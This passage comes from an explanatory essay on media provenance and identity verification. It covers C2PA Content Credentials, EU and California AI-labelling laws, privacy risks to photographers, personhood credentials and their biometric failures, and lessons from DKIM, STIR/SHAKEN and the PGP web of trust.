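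The proposal works badly with current platforms. In the September test, platforms removed most manifests, but SynthID watermarks survived. A compressed copy no longer matches the stored hash, so a tool that followed the proposal would show no result even if it found a watermark indicating AI involvement. Young and colleagues accept that tools must choose between showing a little reliable information and showing much more that is less reliable. They also expect most files to produce no result until more people use Content Credentials.

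Showing no AI notice still seems less harmful for a photograph like Quince's, because a misleading notice can discredit an honest witness's evidence, while having no notice leaves viewers roughly where they started. The case for showing thumbnails and edited regions is weaker, because Young and colleagues left it to later research to study in detail how people respond to them. According to *Unspectacular Feed*, researchers still understand little about how to connect disclosures to the particular parts of an image that AI has altered. Diners who see the marked crumb might understand what was edited, or they might see "AI" and stop reading.

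### What the law requires

Governments have begun to require some of these signals. Abbas and colleagues counted 71 new laws and policies on false or harmful online information in 2025, up from 11 in 2016, and found that newer rules increasingly concern provenance and how platforms operate.

In the European Union, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. Generative AI providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. Those with systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Cobalt, companies don't have to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August. A law adopted in July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act but did not change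 the substance of these duties (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

The marking rule covers text as well as pictures and sound. Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*, reports that Anthropic has set out how it will mark text from its chatbot Claude. Such marks may eventually help readers identify reviews written by chatbots, but only if the marks survive copying and rewriting.

Article 50 also requires organisations that publish deepfakes, or AI-generated text on matters of public interest, to label them visibly as such. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, which would cover many ordinary users. Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, notes a further exemption for AI-assisted content that a person reviews before publication. A newspaper could therefore leave the label off an article that a chatbot drafted and an editor approved. So the absence of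 a label can mean that a person took responsibility for the text without writing it.

Article 50 doesn't require social media platforms to preserve the marks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to elections, public security and other interests. It lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one way to do this but doesn't directly require them. The accompanying election guidelines recommend that labels stay with content when people reshare it.

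California's rules are more specific about platforms. The state's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, and a law signed on 30 September amended it. According to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), the amendment removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so the Act now covers smaller AI companies too. It also dropped a requirement to offer users a visible label. Companies must still embed hidden marks in images, video and audio, as far as technically feasible, and provide a free tool for checking them. These duties don't cover text.

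A second law signed that day revised the duties that large online platforms will have from 1 January 2027. GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) reproduces its text. Platforms will have to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and tell users whether it identifies the content as AI-made or as captured by a device such as a camera. They must also let users inspect the data, and may not knowingly remove it where keeping it is technically feasible. TechInformed reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation.

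This duty would help Quince most because it covers evidence that a picture came from a camera as well as evidence that a machine made it. If Quince posted the photograph of the lamb on a large platform, the platform would have to keep the phone's manifest, where feasible, and name the device. The platform wouldn't have to display personal information, so it could leave out any signed claim about who took the picture. It could also meet the inspection requirement by linking to another website, so a diner would have to leave the page to read the full record.

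## Who loses privacy or access, and who gains power

From January 2027, California will forbid large platforms from knowingly stripping the manifest from Quince's photograph of the lamb. This will help diners tell whether a camera took the picture, but it could also help the restaurant owner identify Quince. Even a manifest without a name may record where and when Quince took the picture.

Suppose the owner gets hold of several restaurants' booking lists. If N people in the city eat out, and a share p of them visited a given restaurant on a given evening, the number of strangers who match j of Quince's photographs by chance is about

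N × pʲ

If there are 100,000 diners and 200 eat at each restaurant, p is 0.002. One photograph leaves about 200 candidates. Two narrow the list to Quince, anyone who was at the table both times, and an average of 0.4 strangers. If the manifests gave only the month, and 5,000 different people ate at each restaurant that month, the owner would need about four photographs to narrow the list about as far.

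Unsigned photographs often carry the same dates and places in their metadata. But anyone can edit that metadata, so Quince could plausibly deny that it is accurate.

### What a manifest can reveal

Cameras and editing programs can automatically write precise locations and details about the creator into a manifest, as World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (2025) explains. Users can redact only some kinds of information. The coalition concedes in its own assessment of possible harms that redacted information "may still be accessible" in some cases, and that malicious actors, including states, could misuse the system.

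The coalition argues in its defence that none of this information is compulsory. C2PA's early document *Due Diligence Actions* says the standard requires no sensitive information and lets people sign anonymously or under a pseudonym. The World Privacy Forum replies that the companies building products could override these protections.

*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (2026), by the human rights group WITNESS, uses seven fictional scenarios to show how this might happen. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several of them. In one, a documentary filmmaker installs editing software that asks for her name, email address and country. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that turns this off is in an advanced panel she has never opened. She films managers confronting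 workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip to a press freedom group, believing she is anonymous, but the file contains her name.

Leaving out the name would not always be enough. In another scenario, a human rights organisation removes identifying details from footage of war crimes, but the manifest still shows which signing tool it used. The organisation has openly signed other work with the same tool, which few people in the conflict zone use. A hostile government can compare the two sets of files and work out who was filming.

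Viewers may lose privacy too, because some checking software contacts an outside server, which can log the viewer's network address, the time and the file. Techdirt also quotes a warning that a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials, without any change to the C2PA specification.

WITNESS does not oppose signing itself. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) welcomes Apple's new feature and recalls that the group began building tools for trustworthy photographs and video about fifteen years ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria as fake. Jacobo Castellanos, who presented the surveillance report in July, also co-chairs the coalition's task force on threats and harms, according to Tech Policy Press' *Jacobo Castellanos*. In WITNESS's *Trustworthy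 by Design*, Castellanos calls for infrastructure that "does two things at once", authenticating content and protecting the people who make it. The scenarios show what the standard permits and are good reasons to change the default settings, but they can't establish how often anyone has been harmed.

### Signing without naming the signer

People need different amounts of protection. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) describes a range from pseudonyms to full anonymity, with the example of a photographer who wants to show an affiliation but not a name. An earlier draft by Paquin also describes a Banksy-style artist who wants people to recognise each new work as coming from the same anonymous person, and a whistleblower who signs a secret recording with a work credential.

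A certificate in an invented name would serve the artist, who can sign everything with one key. It would not protect the whistleblower, because the employer issued the certificate and knows who has it. The whistleblower could instead publish a zero-knowledge proof in place of the signature. If C is the claim in the manifest, the proof would show that the signer knows a certificate and a signature s for which both of these checks succeed:

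Verify(employer's key, certificate)

Verify(certified key, H(C), s)

The proof would show the public, and even the employer, only that somebody with a certificate from this employer signed the recording. The protection this gives depends on how many employees have certificates. The whistleblower is fairly safe if there are 5,000, but the cryptography hardly helps if only three of them attended the recorded meeting.

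Hiding the certificate makes revocation harder, since a checker can't look it up. The proof could also show that the certificate isn't on a list of revoked ones, but C2PA's specification forbade such lists in the version that Golaszewski and colleagues examined. Existing software is another obstacle. According to Paquin, version 2.0 of the core specification accepts only ordinary X.509 certificates for the main signature. A separate identity assertion can use other kinds of credential, but it supplements the main signature without hiding it.

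*The Birthmark Standard* (2026) argues that zero-knowledge proofs take too much computation for battery-powered cameras that have to respond within milliseconds. Its design instead gives the manufacturer an encrypted token to validate and hides each camera among a group. That is sensible if the camera must do everything when the shutter opens, but the whistleblower has more time. The camera could attach an ordinary signature to the recording, and a computer could produce the proof before publication.

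Hiding the signer still leaves the rest of the manifest. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes replacing a sensitive assertion with a proof of some less revealing fact about it. For example, if the signed location is (x, y), a witness could prove that

(x − a)² + (y − b)² ≤ R²

where (a, b) is a public point, such as the city hall, and R is a distance the witness chooses. In a district with 5,000 residents per square kilometre, a radius of one kilometre would hide the witness among about 16,000 people, and a radius of 100 metres among about 160. An ordinary redaction would remove the location altogether, and viewers would then have no signed evidence that the picture came from this city. This is better for both sides, but it wouldn't have saved the human rights organisation in the scenario, because it was the tool's signature that gave the organisation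 away.

### Regulators and the iris scan

Personhood credentials hide their holders' identities well after enrolment. Most privacy objections concern enrolment, and World has faced more of them than any other issuer. DiResta mentions concerns about how World collects and stores biometric data and whether people who signed up for its cryptocurrency understood the risks.

Kenya suspended World's sign-ups in August 2023. In May 2025 its High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because the company had not properly assessed the risks and had used cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. In January 2025, on similar grounds, Brazil's data protection authority stopped the company from paying for iris scans. A poor person who needs the money may not be consenting freely.

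Other regulators objected to how World handled the data. Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop scanning in March 2024, after complaints that it told people too little, collected minors' data and did not let people withdraw consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told it to stop that May, finding the collection of face and iris images excessive and objecting that World could keep them for up to ten years. In December 2024, the data protection authority in Bavaria, which supervises World for the European Union, ordered it to let people delete their data in a way that complied with EU law.

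World accused the Spanish agency of circumventing EU law and making misleading claims about its technology. World also appealed against the Bavarian order, arguing that it now splits iris codes into encrypted pieces that count as anonymous data. EU law gives people no right to have anonymous data erased.

The argument over deletion is central to the system because World needs some record of each iris to catch people who enrol twice. If it erased every trace of Quince's iris, Quince could get a second credential at another Orb.

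### Honest people who fail the checks

A biometric system can refuse someone by mistake even if the scanner works perfectly well on their eyes. If N people have enrolled and each comparison wrongly reports a match with probability f, the chance that the issuer turns away a genuine newcomer is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

which is close to Nf when Nf is small. Suppose f is one in a trillion. With the 17.9 million people who had signed up for World ID by April 2026, that would be about one newcomer in 56,000. With eight billion people enrolled, it would be about one in 125. The real error rate may be higher or lower, but for any fixed rate the problem grows with the system.

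Biometric checks also fail for physical reasons. DiResta points out that some people have no eyes or hands to scan, that manual labour can wear down fingerprints, and that face recognition may become less reliable as people age. In India, where the national identity system, Aadhaar, uses biometrics for some checks, failed checks have reportedly kept eligible people from food rations and welfare benefits.

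Document checks shut out a different group, people with no official proof of identity. The World Bank has estimated that there are about 850 million of them. Some could use an iris scanner if there were one nearby. World had only about 1.1 million sign-ups in North America, so even in a rich region most people would have to enrol before a site could reasonably demand World's credential.

Signing at capture favours people who can buy recent devices, such as the iPhone 18 Pro. C2PA's *Initial Adoption Assessment* acknowledges that if buyers pay more for content with credentials, marginalised communities and smaller news outlets may lose out because they lack the tools or can't use them consistently without risking their privacy. Photographers whose pictures lack credentials can still publish them, but fewer people may believe or pay for them. WITNESS expects that a significant part of online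 content will never have traceable provenance.

Vouching requires friends who are already members, though it doesn't require identity papers, a scanner or a new phone. DiResta worries about newcomers, isolated people and dissidents. A dissident may have plenty of friends but not want a record of those connections, even one without names.

Writers are sometimes suspected of using AI because of their style. At the error rates in the Korean keystroke study, a site would wrongly flag 50 to 170 of every 1,000 honest writers. The best text detectors hardly ever make that mistake. Readers made the accusations against second-language writers on AskHistorians, so an accurate detector might even protect such writers. But it doesn't help someone who used AI for a legitimate reason. Techdirt objects that a label that only marks a text as involving AI groups non-native speakers and disabled people who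 need the help with people who use AI to deceive.

Offering several checks helps most when different people fail each one. Suppose that 50 of a site's 1,000 honest applicants lack documents and 50 can't use an iris scanner. If the two problems are unrelated, only two or three people will fail both checks. If the same 50 people have both problems, perhaps because they live far from government offices and iris scanners, the second check helps nobody. A site should therefore choose a second check that people excluded by the first can pass, such as an interview or having a local organisation vouch for them.

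Each alternative also makes cheating easier, because the restaurant owner can open one more account with each extra issuer. For a review site, that seems a fair trade for admitting people who would otherwise have no account. It would be much harder to justify in an election, where a single extra vote is a serious fault.

### Who can refuse whom

All these systems give somebody the power to turn people away.

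| Who decides | What they can refuse | What someone they refuse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate issuers and keepers of trust lists | To recognise a person's or product's signature | Find another issuer, or checking software with a different list |
| Device makers | To put signing in cheap or older models, or to keep a certificate valid | Buy another device |
| Credential companies | To enrol someone or replace a lost credential | Complain under the contract, or use another issuer that the site accepts |
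| States | To issue papers, or to permit publication without credentials | Go to court, where the courts are independent |
| Platforms | To open an account, accept an issuer or show a badge | Appeal to the platform, or leave |
| Established publishers | To commission or vouch for an unknown writer | Build an audience elsewhere |

Some companies hold more than one of these positions. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* says that the company has sat on C2PA's steering committee since March 2022 and is now its co-chair. A camera maker therefore helps write the rules for showing that a camera took a picture. Sony also offers its own technology for checking whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat picture on a screen. This addresses a weakness of signed photographs that camera makers are well placed to solve, but a photographer whose genuine picture fails the test needs Sony to explain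 why.

*The Birthmark Standard* argues that companies that verify photographs may have commercial interests that conflict with the public's. It proposes a shared record run by a consortium. This would prevent any one company from controlling the record, but someone would still have to decide who may join.

C2PA began as a voluntary standard, but AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* predicts that many companies will adopt it to comply with the new laws in California and the European Union. The coalition's committees could then affect people who have never heard of the coalition when they decide which certificates to accept.

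DiResta argues that many private issuers, which may seem safer than the state to people who fear surveillance, still rely on government documents, and that their customers usually have only a contract, a help desk and the option of leaving. Governments, for all their dangers, have developed administrative procedures over decades. Leaving a private issuer helps little if banks and employers accept only that company's credential. DiResta calls this prospect a "personhood oligopoly", in which a few large issuers control access to economic or civic life.

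Relying on reputation also gives some people control over who is trusted. When trust on the small review site started with Medlar, members unknown to Medlar's contacts began with none. Established newspapers and well-known critics have a similar advantage on the open web because they already have a record, while newcomers have to earn one as readers become more suspicious. The established names can also more easily afford signing tools, so signatures may increase their advantage.

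### From one use to the next

DiResta supports personhood credentials but warns that a useful credential rarely stays confined to its first purpose. The American Social Security number began in 1936 to keep records of payments, and the paper card carried a notice not to use it for identification. Its use spread because reusing it saved the trouble of creating another number. In 1943 an executive order required federal agencies to use it in new systems that needed to identify people. The tax authority adopted it in 1962, banks had to collect it from 1970, and private companies took it up because nearly everybody had one.

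Personhood credentials could spread for the same reason. Once most people have one, a site can demand it with almost no effort or expense, even if it has no problem with false accounts. Age checks already give sites a reason to demand some proof. In *Zero Knowledge Proofs Aren't Age Verification Silver Bullets*, Barnett (2026) reports that about half of American states have an online age-verification law and that EU countries are moving towards a common app. Barnett argues that zero-knowledge proofs do not remove the risks. They limit what a site learns from each proof, but not how many sites ask for one.

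The public appears to distinguish between these uses. DiResta's survey found broad willingness to use credentials for finance or medicine, but only about a quarter of respondents would accept them on social media. DiResta adds that this willingness depends on the credentials remaining optional. Americans worry about scams, but also about surveillance and data breaches.

A review site is closer to social media than to a bank. If its members felt as the respondents did and acted on it, a compulsory credential would drive away about three-quarters of its honest reviewers. Fewer would probably leave in practice, since people often accept a check when refusing would mean losing something they value. High enrolment would then show only that members had no good alternative, not that they approved.

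DiResta proposes to limit the spread of proof requirements by matching them to the setting. Banks and hospitals could use stronger checks, participants in a public consultation would only have to show that each is a different person, and much of the internet would require no proof. DiResta also says that no single issuer, document or kind of biometric should be the only way to gain recognition, and points to guidance from the US standards agency NIST on offering several routes and handling exceptions, and to Estonia, where citizens can see who has looked at their data and when.

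A log like Estonia's would be hard to adapt to personhood credentials, because the issuer is not supposed to know where Quince uses the credential and so has nothing to record. Quince's phone could keep a private list of every site that asked for a proof, so that Quince could at least see how often this happened.

Appeals are difficult for a related reason. If the review site bans Quince, Quince can appeal under the same pseudonym, and the site can reread the reviews. Someone whom an iris scanner mistakes for an existing member would find it harder to appeal. The issuer has deliberately avoided knowing who the existing member is, so it can't call that member in and compare the two people. It could offer another scan or a meeting with a human examiner, which DiResta's proposal for several trusted referees would allow. But the examiner would sometimes have to admit a person on judgement alone,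 and a cheat could ask for the same meeting.

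## Systems that combine signatures with reputation

Signatures and reputation can work together. A signature can give a source a stable name, and readers can use that name's reputation to decide what to expect from the source. For example, an issuer may enrol someone whom its iris scanner rejected. It relies on a person's judgement to do this, then signs a credential so that other sites can rely on that judgement too.

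Suppose a review appears under Quince's name. Let a be the chance that it really comes from Quince, g the chance that a person composed it if it does, and g₀ the same chance for an impostor's review. A reader's estimate is

P(human) = ag + (1 − a)g₀

Suppose a reader who knows Quince's record puts the chance that a human wrote a genuine Quince review at g = 0.95, and the chance for an impostor's review at g₀ = 0.1. If three in ten reviews under Quince's name come from impostors, the estimate that a human wrote any one of them is about 0.70. A signature that raises a, the chance that the review is really Quince's, to 0.99 raises the estimate to 0.94. The same signature on a stranger's review, where g is only 0.5, would give an estimate of about 0.50, because only a record can improve g. Email and telephone networks have used both signatures and reputation for years.

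### Email

Anyone can type any address into an email's From line. DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) lets a domain's owner, such as a bank, sign its messages. The bank's server hashes the text and some of the headers, signs the result with a secret key, and adds the signature to the message, along with the bank's domain name and a label for the key, called a selector. The receiving server uses the domain name and selector to look up the public key in the internet's directory of domain names, then checks the signature. Only someone who controls the bank's entry in that directory can publish a key there, so DKIM doesn't need separate certificate issuers.

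*DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Development, Deployment, and Operations* (Hansen, Siegel and colleagues, 2010) stresses that a valid signature shows only that the domain took responsibility for the message and that the signed parts arrived unchanged. It doesn't show that the content is true, or even that the From line is correct. The receiving server has to look up the domain's reputation separately.

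They advise attaching that reputation to the domain and never to the selector, which identifies a particular key. Otherwise, a bank that replaced a stolen key would lose its reputation.

Google's mail service combined the two early on. Taylor (2006), in *Sender Reputation in a Large Webmail Service*, describes authenticating the sending domain and then using its reputation to classify it as spammy or not. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, in *The War Against Spam*, explain that Google counts the spam and the wanted mail from each source, using automatic filters and users' clicks on "Report Spam" and "Not Spam". A simple score of this kind would be

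R = wanted messages / all messages

A domain that sent 10,000 messages, 200 of them spam, would score 0.98. Without authentication, a spammer who used a bank's address as the sender would benefit from the bank's score and then ruin it. A new domain has no score, and Hansen and colleagues recommend strong filtering for unknown senders.

Spammers authenticate their mail too, including with SPF, a related check in which a domain lists the servers that may send its mail. Techdirt's *Spammers Continue To Be The Biggest (By Far) Supporters Of Email Authentication* reports an early study in which 84% of emails using SPF were spam. Taylor and colleagues describe how spammers also open thousands of accounts at established mail services because those services authenticate outgoing mail and have good reputations.

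*Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (Luo, Young and colleagues, 2024) examines more than 800,000 phishing emails that reached business accounts in 2020 and January 2021. Over a third came from highly reputable networks, including Amazon's and Microsoft's. In the first month, 10.1% of phishing emails and 10.0% of clean emails passed both SPF and DKIM. DMARC, which lets a domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails these checks, separated the two groups better. Of the clean emails, 30.0% passed it, compared with 10.4% of phishing emails. The sample leaves out mail that filters had already blocked, so it can't show how many forgeries the checks stopped.

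Signing seems to have made forged addresses less useful. *PiMRef* (2025) found that only 10% of the emails in an open phishing collection forged the sender's address. The rest typically came from addresses their senders could legitimately use, and deceived people through the name or the text. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* reports that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 75% after Google began requiring some form of authentication. Google then set stricter rules for bulk senders, and Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figure of 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024.

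A spammer who starts signing emails also drops out of the unauthenticated total, so those figures don't measure spam. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that Gmail's filters were still blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted emails a day. Cloudflare, which sells email security, says that 89% of unwanted messages passed authentication checks.

Receivers can't reject all unsigned mail either. DMARCPulse's *Why 46% of All Emails Fail DMARC* (2026) cites an analysis of 450 million emails in which 44% had no valid DKIM signature, and it attributes much of the DMARC failure to legitimate senders' mistakes. A missing signature is informative only when the source always signs. Virus Bulletin's *DKIM usage shows significant growth* (2009) notes that if a company that phishers often imitate signs all its mail, receivers can discard any unsigned mail sent in its name. Similarly, if Quince signed every review,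 regular readers could discard unsigned reviews posted under Quince's name.

Email therefore supports the idea of a stable name with a track record, but the name usually belongs to an organisation. If a bank employee pastes a chatbot's letter into an email, the bank's server will sign it like any other email.

### Telephone calls

American phone companies use a similar system, STIR/SHAKEN, to sign callers' numbers. According to the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), the company where a call starts signs a short record containing the caller's number, the company's name and an attestation level, which grades how much the company knows about the caller. The company that delivers the call checks the signature. Eleven approved issuers provide the certificates used for signing.

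TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) shows how many robocalls, or automated calls, carried each level. TransNexus sells robocall-blocking tools, and its figures come from hundreds of phone companies that use them.

| Level | What the signing company asserts | Share of calls received | Robocalls among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It knows the customer and has verified the customer's link to the number | 33.8% | 1.6% |
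| B | It knows the customer but has not verified the link to the number | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | It usually has no relationship with the caller, as with calls from abroad | 8.0% | 7.8% |

The three levels add up to 47.5% of calls, but TransNexus counts 54.8% as signed and does not explain the difference. The table implies about 5.4 robocalls at level A, 2.2 at level B and 6.2 at level C in every 1,000 calls. An A-level call is much less likely to be a robocall than a C-level call, but about two in five of the robocalls across the three levels still have level A, the highest.

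One reason is that phone companies grade their own customers. The ten companies with the highest proportion of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those calls an A. The FCC cites a bankers' association study of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or a B.

Phone companies feed the grade into programs that also analyse other call data and then block calls or label them as spam. These labels act as a reputation system for callers, but false grades make them less accurate. A low grade can also hurt honest people. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, told the FCC that C-level grades could get its users' calls blocked or marked as spam.

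A signed number can't show whether the voice on the line is real. The phone company signs the record during call setup, before anyone speaks, and the record contains nothing about the voice. Lingo Telecom gave A-level attestations to 3,978 robocalls that played a cloned voice of Joe Biden. Lingo had accepted its customer's general assurance about the displayed numbers, which were also false. If the customer had held those numbers, the attestations would have been correct even though the voice was fake. Zoom's badge at least compares a face on the screen with an earlier scan.

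In May 2026 the FCC proposed rules on what evidence a company needs before it awards an A. A customer's general promise to use only its own numbers would no longer be enough. The FCC also wants the system's governing body to investigate certificate issuers that supply companies responsible for many illegal calls. To the FCC's knowledge, the governing body had never suspended or removed an issuer.

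Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* that the FCC voted on 19 November to ban several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* adds that internet phone companies will need new national-security certifications for such access. Regulators evidently think they must vet the companies that sign calls as well as check the signatures.

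### The PGP web of trust

PGP, a program for encrypting and signing messages, was designed to work without central issuers. Its creator, Phil Zimmermann, described a "web of trust" in the 1992 manual for version 2.0, in which users would certify one another's keys and each user would decide whose certifications to accept.

Suppose Quince meets Medlar, checks Medlar's identity papers and confirms that a short code for Medlar's public key matches the one on Quince's computer. Quince then signs a statement that the key belongs to Medlar. A friend of Quince's who has never met Medlar can set PGP to accept any key signed by one fully trusted person or three partly trusted people. If the friend fully trusts Quince, the program accepts Medlar's key. People held key-signing parties to do many of these checks at once.

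The largest group of keys connected to one another in both directions had about 18,000 members in early 2003 and 62,000 at the start of 2018. By May 2019 it had shrunk to about 57,500. Joining usually meant meeting existing members, which was difficult for people in remote places. Users also had to look after their secret keys for years. Early certificates had no expiry dates, so people who lost a key could keep receiving messages they could not read.

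Long chains of introductions were also unreliable. If each person in a chain checks keys properly with probability c, and the people are independent, a chain of k people is sound with probability

cᵏ

If c is 0.9, this is 0.66 for four people and 0.53 for six. Short chains between strangers may exist, as PGP's supporters often argued, but a user still has to trust everyone in the chain.

The small size of PGP's web of trust suggests that few people will do this much work for a benefit they seldom notice, but it is weak evidence against vouching in general. PGP users certified only that a key belonged to a named person, so they could certify a fraud's key as confidently as an honest author's. PGP kept no record of anyone's conduct and did not penalize careless certifiers. The count also leaves out people who exchanged keys with a few friends and never joined the main group.

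DKIM spread much further because mail administrators do the signing and most users never handle a key. Hansen and colleagues expected this difference because they doubted that many people would protect keys on their own computers as well as an administrator could. Vouch, which some software projects use, also leaves most of the work to a few maintainers, and its members get something they want in return.

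### Signing who posted a picture

In October 2025, the software developer Tim Bray proposed that social media servers should sign pictures for their users. A server already has a record of which account uploaded a picture and when, because the user had to log in. It could add those two facts to the picture's Content Credentials and sign them with its own key.

Bray imagines a street photographer who uploads a picture of federal agents raiding a market stall. The server asks whether to sign it, and the photographer agrees. Viewers then see a badge that links to the photographer's account and to the server's home page. The badge doesn't certify that the picture is genuine, but viewers can look through the account's earlier pictures and decide whether its owner seems likely to deceive them.

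If someone reposts the signed file with a false caption, the badge still leads back to the photographer. If someone changes the lighting, the pixels no longer match the signed file and the badge disappears. A thief could remove the credentials and have a server sign the picture again under the thief's account. The new signature would be valid but have a later date, and viewers would have to judge the thief's record instead of the photographer's. They might not discover the earlier post unless somebody searched for it.

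Bray wanted this to work for small servers run by clubs or groups of friends, which would never qualify for a list of verified news publishers, so he suggested using the key that each server already has for secure web connections. One reader replied that security specialists advise against using one key for two purposes, and suggested a separate signing key that the server would publish at a fixed address on its site. The secure connection would authenticate that key each time software fetched it, and the server could replace or revoke it. This is better than Bray's version because a fault in the picture-signing program wouldn't endanger the key that protects users' passwords.

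Another reader pointed out that web certificates expire quickly. Bray answered that software could check whether the certificate was valid on the date in the picture's record. But the server supplies that date, so anyone who later stole its key could sign a new picture with an old date. An independent timestamp covering the signed record would prevent this.

The most serious objection is that a signed picture of the raid would help the agents find the photographer's account and prove that it had posted the picture. Bray made signing optional, and the account can use a pseudonym. However, in Bray's example, commenters mock an unsigned copy as a probable fake. If most people signed, a frightened witness would have to choose between being believed and being harder to find. The server also stores more information about the account than viewers can see, and a court might order its disclosure.

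A review site could sign Quince's text in the same way. Readers who found a copy elsewhere could then trace it to six years of earlier reviews, which are better evidence of who wrote it than the signature is.

### When a reputable signer was wrong

The BBC has a much stronger reputation than most online accounts, and it signs some of its work. Its Verify team published its first article with Content Credentials on 4 March 2024, according to beSpacific. The credentials told readers where a picture or video came from and how the BBC had checked it.

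One of the videos showed an incident at a cemetery in Haiti. In a correction dated 28 March on *Transparency tool launched by BBC Verify*, the BBC says that some of the gunfire sound came from an older, unrelated video. A social media user had edited it in. The BBC muted that passage and changed its commentary.

A signature could not have caught this, because the BBC really had published the video. The journalists had checked it and made a mistake. But the credentials showed whose check had failed, and the BBC's reputation gave it a reason to admit the error publicly, whereas an anonymous account could have deleted the video and said nothing.

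The correction still might not reach everyone. Someone who had saved the original file would have a copy whose signature still matched its contents, with nothing in it to show that the BBC had corrected it. Revoking the BBC's key would be too drastic, because it would cast doubt on every other video signed with it. The BBC would need a way to withdraw a single statement, and checking software would have to look for such withdrawals.

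### What a joined system needs

A source needs a name that survives a change of key, as a domain does in DKIM. It also needs to keep using that name. Suppose readers have properly checked n of a source's reviews and found no deception. They can be 95% confident that the rate of deception is below x, where

(1 − x)ⁿ = 0.05

After 30 checks, x is about 10%. If Quince had spread those reviews over ten names, each name would have only three, and x would be about 63%. Hansen and colleagues warn mail senders against dividing their messages among too many names. The formula holds only if the checked reviews are a fair sample and Quince's habits don't change. Checking authorship is harder than checking the lamb, so even a long record may contain few useful checks.

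The record should also be portable. Quince's six years of reviews are of little use if the site closes or bans Quince unfairly. If Quince signs each review, another site can confirm that the same key signed them all. But Quince could bring only the good ones and leave out the complaints, so the old site should sign a summary of the whole record, including bans and corrections. Moving a record also links two accounts to the same person, which personhood credentials try to prevent, so Quince has to be the one who decides whether to move it.

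Revocation has to cover keys as well as single statements. With DKIM, a domain can publish an empty entry in place of a key, and receivers then ignore that key's signatures. This suits email, because receivers usually check a message soon after it arrives. If Quince revoked a key in the same way, six years of honest reviews would appear unsigned. As with a revoked camera certificate, trustworthy timestamps would let readers still accept the reviews that Quince signed before the theft.

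Recovery is harder than revocation because a thief with Quince's key can also sign a request to replace it. Quince therefore needs a way to prove their identity without the key. Quince could name five friends in advance and let any three of them approve a new key. If a thief had an independent 10% chance of fooling each friend, the chance of fooling at least three would be under 1%. If Quince had an independent 80% chance of reaching each friend, recovery would succeed about 94% of the time. The friends should meet Quince in person, because one good clone of Quince's voice might fool all five over the phone.

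Recovery also makes accounts harder to sell. Someone who buys Quince's account runs the risk that Quince will go to the friends, report a theft and take it back. This risk will probably lower what buyers pay and how many owners sell, which helps reputation work as a bond. Portable records have the opposite effect, because a record that every site accepts is worth more to a buyer. A system that makes records portable should therefore also make recovery easy.

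Newcomers need a way to start without giving the restaurant owner forty fresh votes. A site could show every review but give new accounts less weight in the restaurant's average. For example, after n reviews that have held up when other diners checked them, an account's next rating might count for

w = (n + 1)/(n + 10)

A first rating would count for 0.1, and a rating after ten good reviews for 0.55. The owner's forty new accounts would together have the weight of four full reviewers. A personhood credential could further reduce the number of accounts the owner could open, and a vouch from an established member could let a newcomer start at a higher weight. An honest newcomer's careful first review would have little effect on the average, but other diners could still read it and ask about the meal.
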